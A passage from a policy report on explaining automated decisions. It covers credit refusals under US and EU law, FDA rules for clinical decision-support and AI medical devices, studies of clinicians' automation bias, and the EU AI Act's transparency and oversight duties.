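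Courts may also reverse the change. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. According to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the Bureau acknowledged that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

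### The EU right to an explanation of a score

In the EU, the right to an explanation of a loan decision depends on whether the decision was automated rather than whether the loan was refused. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about the "logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects.

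In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice counted some credit scores as automated decisions. It did so because it was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, applicants would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The ruling lets applicants ask the agency.

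In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what a credit agency must tell a person it has assessed automatically. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not meet this requirement, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

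For the applicant with 90 points, a US letter could list "length of credit history; card balances". An explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested might add that the pass mark was 140 and that average card balances would have raised the score only to 105. The applicant would then know that paying the cards down to the average would not be enough. The EU explanation is more useful for planning, although it may still omit most of how the model works.

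It also reveals more about the model, so agencies often object that it would expose trade secrets. Under the 2025 ruling, an agency that objects must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. A country may not pass a law that generally puts trade secrets first. Even if the applicant never sees the weights, an independent body can compare them with the explanation.

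The EU right also has gaps. Applicants normally have to ask for the information, whereas a US lender must send them either the reasons or a notice that they can request them. The EU right is also weaker if a loan officer genuinely makes the decision and gives the score little weight, although Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that people make with the help of high-risk systems.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package. One would make clear that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Another would let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. As proposed, neither would change the wording on "logic involved", but the second could give companies a new ground to refuse applicants who want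 the information for a lawsuit. Anyone basing a requirement on the GDPR should check the text in force.

### Whether lenders' tools find the true reasons

Both legal systems assume that a lender can find out why its model produced a score. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, tested this assumption with researchers from Stanford in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022. They applied open-source explanation tools and tools from seven technology companies to credit models ranging from simple to complex. They checked whether each tool identified factors that drove the predictions, whether different tools agreed, and whether the results would help a lender comply with the law.

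Some of the tools reliably identified important factors behind a refusal, even for complex models, but no tool was best on every test, and the results depended on how people chose and used them. A lender using ordinary credit data therefore can't claim that its model is too complex for it to find the true reasons. It also can't prove that its refusal letters are accurate just by naming the tool it used.

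The study did not cover language models that read an application and recommend a decision. Bowen, Price and colleagues tested several of these in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They gave the models real mortgage applications, varying only the applicant's stated race and credit score. On average, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same chance of approval. Instructing the models to avoid bias largely eliminated the gap in approvals.

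These models are much older than the ones available in late 2026, so current systems may not show a gap of the same size. The method of testing is still useful because the researchers could change one detail and see how it affected the recommendation, without asking the model for its reasons or believing them. If a language model wrote a letter with false reasons, Regulation B would treat it like any other false letter.

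Checking a language model's reasons takes more work than checking a scorecard's. The model may give different answers to the same application, so an examiner would have to run each version of the application many times and compare approval rates. The model also has no scorecard points for the examiner to rank. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so it provides no guidance on these checks.

A lender could limit the problem by using the language model only to extract figures from documents and letting a scorecard make the decision. The reasons would then come from the scorecard and be easy to check. But if the language model misread a bank statement, the refusal letter could accurately give "income" as the scorecard's reason even though the income figure was wrong. An examiner should therefore compare a sample of the extracted figures with the original documents.

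### What an examiner can verify

Suppose an examiner is checking the refusal of the applicant with 90 points, and has the file, the scorecard and the lender's comparison group. The examiner first confirms that the scorecard caused the refusal, rather than an officer or a fixed rule. The examiner then recalculates the shortfalls to check whether the letter names the right factors.

The examiner has to rank every factor in the model, not just those in the letter, to find what the lender left out. Suppose the letter gave "card balances" and "time in current job". Both would pass if the examiner tested only the listed factors, since each lowered the score relative to the group. But the letter would omit the 35 points lost on credit history and include a factor worth only 2. Finally, the examiner checks whether the wording is specific enough for the applicant to recognise what the lender counted.

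A letter that passes all these checks could still come from an unfair scorecard. Scoring applicants on length of credit history may disadvantage young people or recent immigrants, and the calculation would be the same whether or not the lender had a good reason to use that factor. To assess fairness, the examiner needs refusal rates by group, evidence of how well each factor predicts repayment, and a legal standard that makes unequal effects relevant.

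Improving on the factors listed in the letter also does not guarantee approval. An examiner can rerun the scorecard with better values and find, as in this case, that the applicant needs to improve on two factors at once. That result holds only for the current scorecard and pass mark, and the lender may change both before the applicant has built up a longer credit history.

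## Explaining the output of a medical device

In US medical law, unlike lending law, an explanation can determine whether software is regulated. Software that advises clinicians on non-urgent care may not count as a medical device if the clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. Software that reads medical images or raises urgent alarms is a regulated device however well it explains its output, and the FDA judges it mainly on performance. Experiments give some support to this emphasis, because explanations have done little to help clinicians notice when a model is wrong.

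### The exemption for decision support

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a software function is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor such as a heart monitor.
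2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

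Only the fourth condition concerns explanation. An app that classified moles from photographs and explained every step would still be a device, because it analyses an image. Software that advises patients directly would also be a device, even if it explained its advice. Software that analyses repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because those readings are a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result is medical information.

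A developer normally decides whether its own product meets the conditions, so a hospital may start using the software before any official has seen the explanation. The government can still remove the exemption from a particular function, but only after giving notice, taking comments and finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What a clinician must be able to review

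The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the inputs and their relevance, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the individual patient and identify missing or unexpected data. Most of this is documentation and behavioural evidence, and a clinician could read all of it without learning why the software made a particular recommendation.

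Two of the FDA's examples suggest this would not be enough. In the first, software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the clinician the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength, the basis of the ranking and the studies that best match the patient. The clinician can read the same evidence and disagree, so the software meets the fourth condition.

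In the second example, software uses the radiologist's report and the patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports its overall performance. The software fails the condition because the developer does not properly disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about whether the training and test data were independent, and does not tell the clinician which key variables influenced the recommendation.

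The FDA does not require a readable model. It lets developers summarise machine learning methods, among others, but expects them to explain the basis for the output adequately, however complex the software is. A developer with an opaque model would therefore probably add a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of the most influential factors. The guidance does not recommend testing whether such a list matches what the model computed. It mentions only that some developers may need usability testing, which can show that clinicians understand the list but cannot establish its accuracy.

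Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, had already asked whether such software could provide explanations a doctor can understand. The chemotherapy recommendation is much easier to explain because it rests on published studies. The mammogram software learned patterns from past cases, and a clinician can't look up those patterns.

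### Urgent decisions and the 2026 revision

The FDA does not accept that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency, because they are unlikely to have enough time. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. This bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared, and it grows when time is short. The agency lists sepsis alerts as an example of software that remains a medical device, so Bayesian Health could not have avoided regulation by better summarizing the factors behind its flag.

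The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without asking for public comment. Software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third condition, but under one of the changes, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

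The other change moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. Covington observes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions stayed the same and that it still has not defined "time-critical". Developers have to infer the boundary from examples:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | No enforcement, if the clinician can review the basis |
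| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | No enforcement, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Device |
| Uses daily measurements to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care | Device |

The last example is the hardest to apply, since the FDA calls the decision time-critical but doesn't say how far ahead the software predicts. A developer whose software predicts events over the next two weeks can't tell from these examples whether the FDA would treat it as time-critical.

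The exemption lets a developer explain the software's recommendations instead of submitting it for FDA review. The mammogram software might not need clearance if its developer disclosed the missing information. If the developer could not do so, the software would be a device, and the developer would have to satisfy the FDA with evidence that it was safe and effective. That evidence need not include an accurate explanation of each recommendation. Higher stakes therefore bring more scrutiny of the product but can make explaining it less important legally.

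This makes sense if clinicians catch errors by reviewing the basis for an output, but less sense if they read a plausible list of factors and agree with it.

### What the FDA asks of AI devices

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft the FDA issued in January 2025, describes the evidence the agency expects. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Even a final version would only make recommendations, although device law separately requires manufacturers to supply adequate labelling.

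Under the draft, the manufacturer should tell users in the labelling that the device contains AI, what its inputs are, what its output means and how much it does automatically. The labelling should also describe the data used for development and testing, and include performance with confidence intervals and known limitations. The manufacturer should also break performance down by characteristics such as sex, age, ethnicity and severity of disease, and by hospital and type of equipment.

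Confidence intervals matter most for small groups. Suppose a sepsis detector catches 90% of cases in one group of patients. If 40 patients in that group had sepsis during the study, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 96%. With 400 such patients, it narrows to about 87% to 93%. A reviewer who saw only "90%" could not tell how well the device had been tested on that group.

The manufacturer should fix its study plan before testing, and keep the developers from seeing the test data while they build the model. The FDA also warns about devices that reject poor-quality inputs, because the rejected cases may be the difficult ones. Its example is two phone apps that detect a skin disease with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs. If the stricter app rejected 300 of 1,000 photographs and was right about 95% of the rest, while the other rejected 50 and was right about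 90%, the stricter app would look more accurate but give 665 patients a correct answer, compared with 855 for the other. The reviewer needs the number of rejected cases and an analysis of them.

The draft contains little about explaining single outputs. The FDA advises that explanation tools and visualisations can increase a user's confidence but could also "significantly mislead users" if they haven't been designed and validated for those users. Manufacturers who include such tools should test them. The FDA adds that disclosing a serious risk may not control it. For example, if a device often misses a disease in older women, a warning in the manual may not make it safe for them.

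In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British device regulators agreed on transparency principles. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines a device's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, and "explainability" as the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way people understand. The regulators consider it valuable to provide the logic "when this information is available and easily understood". This qualification allows for opaque models, and the principles are only advice on good practice.

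A device may also change after clearance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer and the FDA agree on some changes in advance. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that the plan describes what the manufacturer will modify and how it will assess the result. The FDA's current advice is in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

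Retraining can change the reasons for a model's outputs without changing its accuracy, so a manufacturer that retrains its sepsis model should retest both the list of contributing factors and the error rate. A hospital could ask for both results before it accepts the update.

### Devices that use generative AI

The fourth condition of the exemption assumes that a recommendation has a basis someone can explain. A language model can write a persuasive basis for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks how the agency should evaluate devices built on such models. The paper is not draft guidance and changes no policy. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

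In a discussion paper, the FDA suggests grading each function by how far it directs or takes action and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions are devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to testing, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares to the way doctors are evaluated. A manufacturer cannot test a language model on every possible question, just as a medical board cannot test a doctor on every possible patient. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten elements of the proposed tests, including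 recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, staying within the device's purpose and performing consistently across groups of patients. Another element covers communication, including whether the device encourages automation bias.

None of the ten examines whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. Manufacturers would instead show how the finished product behaves, first on benchmarks and then in more realistic settings. For example, they could run the software alongside normal care with its outputs hidden, or have trained actors play patients. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards. That would move some of the checking from the agency's reviewers to the manufacturer and hospitals.

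A manufacturer can keep the reasons for a device's output checkable by limiting what the language model decides, as a lender does by leaving the decision to a scorecard. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that Innolitics describes as conversation on the outside and "a deterministic protocol on the inside". A reviewer can check such a protocol by reading it, but the conversation still needs testing.

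### EU device law

The EU has no exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. The FDA lists drug interaction alerts among its examples of software that can be exempt. The same product, with the same explanation, can therefore be a medical device in France but not in the United States.

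Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in Class IIa, the second-lowest class. It is in Class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

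The notified body examines the manufacturer's clinical evaluation, risk management and instructions for use. The regulation requires software to be reliable and perform as intended, but doesn't require reasons for individual outputs. As in the United States, a higher class mainly means closer examination of the evidence.

For AI devices that need a notified body, the AI Act would add duties on transparency and human oversight. In December 2025, however, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of those duties would not apply directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements through device law. Manufacturers argue that two overlapping sets of rules duplicate work. But the change would remove an explicit duty to make a device's output interpretable, unless device law restored it. Anyone writing a contract or requirement for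 an EU device should check the proposal's current status and specify the explanation they want instead of relying on the Act to require it.

### Whether explanations help clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind reviewable recommendations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians nine written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. They asked the clinicians to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's condition.

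Some cases came with predictions from an accurate model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for instance, favour pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were heat maps highlighting parts of the X-ray. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
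|---|---|
| Accurate model, prediction only | +2.9 percentage points |
| Accurate model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and this gain could have been chance (95% interval, -2.7 to 7.2 points). Based on the results for predictions shown without heat maps, a hospital would lose the whole benefit of the accurate model if about one prediction in five were as misleading as the biased ones. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might improve the result. The study also used written cases, so clinicians could not examine the patient or ask a colleague.

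An explanation can also make people agree with a model more readily, whether or not the model is right. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays, with explanations that either highlighted part of the image or compared the image with earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw highlighting were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw comparisons. When the advice was wrong, highlighting did not help, and physicians were right only 23.6% of the time with highlighting and 26.1% with comparisons.

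Language models give explanations in prose, which clinicians can question. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to manage written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The trial does not show how much of the improvement in scores came from the reasons the model gave.

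Wrong advice from a language model can do as much damage as wrong predictions from an image model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan received six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, so the training did not fully protect them.

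Current models are far better than the ones in these trials and would give wrong advice less often, which makes the average benefit larger. This improvement does not mean that clinicians have become better at spotting the remaining errors, and a clinician who rarely sees a model fail may check it less carefully.

None of these experiments tested the kind of explanation in the FDA's chemotherapy example, where the clinician can open the studies behind a recommendation. That explanation gives the clinician independent evidence to check, whereas a heat map shows only what supposedly influenced the model. The results are therefore a stronger argument against relying on heat maps than against the exemption.

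### The false hope of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that post-hoc methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may show that a model used one area of a lung, but not whether it responded to signs of pneumonia, the outline of the heart or a texture left by the scanner. The clinician has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used the same features a doctor would have used.

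Like Babic and colleagues, they recommended thorough validation instead, including tests at hospitals that did not supply the training data. They still thought explanations were useful to developers.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) compared saliency maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of abnormality, and used a separate group of radiologists as a human benchmark. GradCAM generally did best, but all seven methods located the abnormalities less well than the benchmark radiologists. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

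A poor match may mean either that the method misrepresented the model or that the model based its prediction on something outside the abnormality. In the second case, the map is accurate and is evidence of a possible problem with the model. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures whether a map is useful for locating disease, but it cannot replace the fidelity tests described earlier.

Rudin's case for readable models is one reply to Ghassemi and colleagues. The two positions are compatible, because Ghassemi and colleagues criticised explanations added to opaque models. Readable models are more useful for software that works from laboratory results and vital signs than for software that reads scans.

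In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) instead concluded that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, the user, the software's role in the decision and how well the explanation has been validated. They examined software that detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. In a Danish trial of that software, dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could have been due to chance. The software on its own had detected more cases than unaided dispatchers. An accurate model does little good if people do not act on its alerts, and dispatchers might have trusted a well-explained alert more.

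That is a reason to test explanations, but greater trust in an alert helps only when the alert is right. A manufacturer that wants credit for an explanation should show that it makes users more likely to follow correct outputs and more likely to reject wrong ones. The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment did not clearly help users reject wrong outputs.

### What a reviewer can check

A hospital considering the sepsis flag can verify its performance most directly by running the software on its own past records, or alongside normal care with the flags hidden, and counting the correct flags, false alarms and missed cases in each group of patients. The published figure of 11.7% correct flags may not hold in a hospital where sepsis is rarer. If sepsis were half as common, and the software still caught the same share of cases and raised false alarms at the same rate among patients without sepsis,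 about 6% of flags would be correct.

The reviewer can also check what the user is told by comparing the labelling with the study report. They can check whether the study included children if the hospital treats them, whether the manual mentions weak results for any group, and whether the screen makes clear when data are missing. A nurse who has read the material the hospital will provide should be able to say what a flag does and doesn't mean.

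Checking how people behave takes an experiment. The hospital could give nurses a set of past cases, some with deliberately wrong flags, and show the list of contributing factors to a randomly chosen half of them. If the nurses who see the list follow more correct flags but also more wrong ones, the list is increasing trust without improving judgment. The manufacturer may have done such a study for the FDA, and the reviewer should ask whether its participants had as little time as nurses do on a ward.

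The reviewer can rarely establish why the software raised a particular flag. If the software applies a published guideline or a readable model, someone can repeat the steps by hand. With an opaque model, the reviewer would need permission to change the inputs and rerun it, and an account of how the manufacturer generates the list of factors. Without both, the hospital should use the list as a guide to where to look in the patient's record, and should not cite it in an investigation as the reason for the flag.

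## Meeting the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act goes further than medical device law by requiring every high-risk system to produce output its users can interpret. The same wording covers software that ranks job applicants, monitors exams or analyses scans. It does not specify how interpretable the output must be, or require anyone to test whether an explanation matches the model. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

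### The duties in order

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Operative words | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider to authorities | "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" | Documentation, with behavioural evidence from tests |
| Logs (Article 12) | Provider builds them in; provider and deployer keep those they control | "automatic recording of events" | None by itself, but a record for later checks |
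| Transparency (Article 13) | Provider to deployer | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | Documentation and behavioural evidence; decision reasons only "where applicable" |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider to the deployer's staff | "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output" | Behavioural evidence, and decision reasons if the system offers them |
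| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Deployer to the person affected | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Decision reasons |

None of these articles requires a readable model or internal evidence.

The technical documentation is for officials. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain, starting with the system's purpose, its version and the other software it works with. The provider must also describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the system's main design choices, data and tests, and include signed test reports. A provider could accurately describe the general logic of a neural network in a few pages without explaining why it ranks one applicant above another.

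Logs should help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must normally keep them for at least six months. Article 12 lists what the logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The list includes the input that led to a match. The article has no such list for hiring, so a provider might record an applicant's score but not the data needed to reproduce it.

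Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these instructions cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and where appropriate its performance for particular groups. The provider must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable".

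Article 14 covers the people who supervise the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable them to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, among other things. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. That awareness may not prevent overreliance, since the physicians who followed planted errors in ChatGPT's advice had all taken a course on using AI.

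Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act places this duty mainly on providers, although over-reliance also depends on where and how people use a system. A recruiter with ten minutes to review 50 applications will rely on the scores whatever the manual advises. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to appoint supervisors with the necessary competence and training. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that this requirement remains, although the 2026 amendment relaxed the general duty to promote AI literacy among staff.

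Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements".

In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) takes this to mean explaining the system's role rather than its output. That distinction is hard to maintain when people mostly follow the output. If a recruiter glances at a ranked list and rejects everyone below 50th place, the ranking is a main element of the decision, so an employer who cannot explain the ranking can hardly explain the decision. The European consumer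 organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision.

The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so an applicant rejected by software without human involvement would normally rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters most when a person makes the decision with the software's help. AlgoSoc expects its practical effect to be limited, partly because of the existing GDPR right.

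### What "appropriate" transparency means

Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", which is whatever lets the provider and deployer meet their other duties. An employer using a high-risk system must understand it well enough to follow the instructions, appoint competent supervisors and monitor the system, as the Act requires. The article does not set a higher level of transparency for more dangerous uses.

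Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so it does take account of the stakes. But it specifies an extra safeguard only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This safeguard does not require a deeper explanation of the match.

Researchers disagree about how much requiring "appropriate" transparency limits the techniques providers can use. Schnurr thinks information about how a system works, performs and fails will usually be enough, because it helps people infer why the system gave an output, and that providers would need readable models or post-hoc explanations only where nothing else could control a serious risk. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) read the same requirements as promoting transparency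 by design instead of post-hoc explanation.

The Act's text gives little support for excluding post-hoc methods, since Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available". But Schnurr's reading may require too little of some systems. A recruiter can know that a system performs well overall without knowing why it ranked a particular applicant 212th. Complying under Schnurr's reading also costs providers less. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave the CERRE project support or input, although CERRE attributes the views to the author alone.

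### Making interpretability testable

Schnurr explains that there is no agreed measure of interpretability, and therefore no obvious pass mark, because interpretability depends on who is trying to understand the system and why. Schnurr mainly proposes separate standards or guidelines for each field, such as hiring or education. These would specify what to measure, how to test it and perhaps which test data to use. They would also specify whether the field needs readable models or post-hoc explanations, based on how well the methods work there and how much they reduce accuracy. The test data would have to change over time so that providers couldn't tune their systems to it.

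Hiring needs its own standard because it is hard to measure whether the software is right. In medicine, testers can often compare a prediction with what happened to the patient, but Schnurr points out that hiring has no clear benchmark for a good choice of employee. An employer also rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done. A provider can measure how often its software agrees with past recruiters, but those recruiters may have been wrong. Behavioural evidence is therefore weaker for a hiring system than for a sepsis flag, and accurate reasons matter more.

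One possible test is whether people can predict what the system will do. Schnurr cites research in which some readable models helped people make such predictions less than opaque ones did. For a hiring system, testers could show recruiters the scores and reasons for some applicants, then ask which of two new applicants the system would rank higher. If the recruiters were right only half the time, the explanations would not be helping them interpret the output. A better result would not prove the stated reasons true, because a factor can help people predict a ranking without causing it.

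Schnurr also suggests a system could report how uncertain it is, which may be more useful than an unreliable explanation. For example, if the pass mark is 70 and the system reports that a score of 68 could easily have been 72, the recruiter knows to read the application.

### The European standards

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one standard, prEN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards have run late, and EU lawmakers gave this as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

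The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that would let manufacturers meet the AI Act and product safety law together. It also extends the Commission's planned guidelines to deployers' duties under Article 26. In the meantime, national authorities offer some advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, but following such advice does not create a presumption of compliance.

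Anyone relying on a standard should check whether it includes a fidelity test. If the standard only requires providers to describe their explanation tools, a provider could fully comply with a tool that gives false reasons.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86, at least formally |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11 to 14 for stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as hiring software |
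| 2 August 2028 | Articles 11 to 14 for high-risk AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin even if the standards are unfinished.

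Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements. This gives providers a reason to release systems early and avoid changing them. A provider that regularly retrains its model may lose the exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change.

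The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant can use the Article 86 right before then. Read literally, the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, so applicants would not have the right for as long as an employer uses an unchanged older system. Their GDPR rights do not depend on these dates.

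The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether much of the AI inside regulated products is high-risk. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count. In a lift, software that detects a person in the doorway would be a safety component, while software that shortens waiting times normally would not. The provider decides the intended purpose, but AI whose failure would endanger people is still a safety component, even if the provider calls it a convenience.

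Several other changes affect who must explain a system and under which law:

- **Machinery** moves out of the Act's main requirements. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- **Medical devices** stay under the main requirements, because the amendment did not include the change that the Commission proposed for them in December 2025.
- **Overlapping product laws** may replace some duties, including those in Articles 11 to 14, if they protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.
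- **Smaller companies** can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this now includes a new category of companies with fewer than 750 staff, within certain financial limits.
- **Suppliers of AI models** must agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs to comply.

Without the last change, a company that builds hiring software on someone else's language model may be unable to investigate why the model gave a score. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the exact wording of the old and new texts.

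### A hiring system from design to complaint

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview for supervisor jobs. One applicant scores 62, below the pass mark of 70, and the screen lists the reason as "limited supervisory experience". In fact, the model lowered the score because of a two-year gap in employment. The explanation tool uses a simpler model that imitates the scores, and it selected experience as the reason because people with gaps often have less supervisory experience.

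Because of this error, the applicant might spend a year gaining experience that makes almost no difference. The chain might also fail to notice possible discrimination, since many people with gaps in employment have been ill or caring for children.

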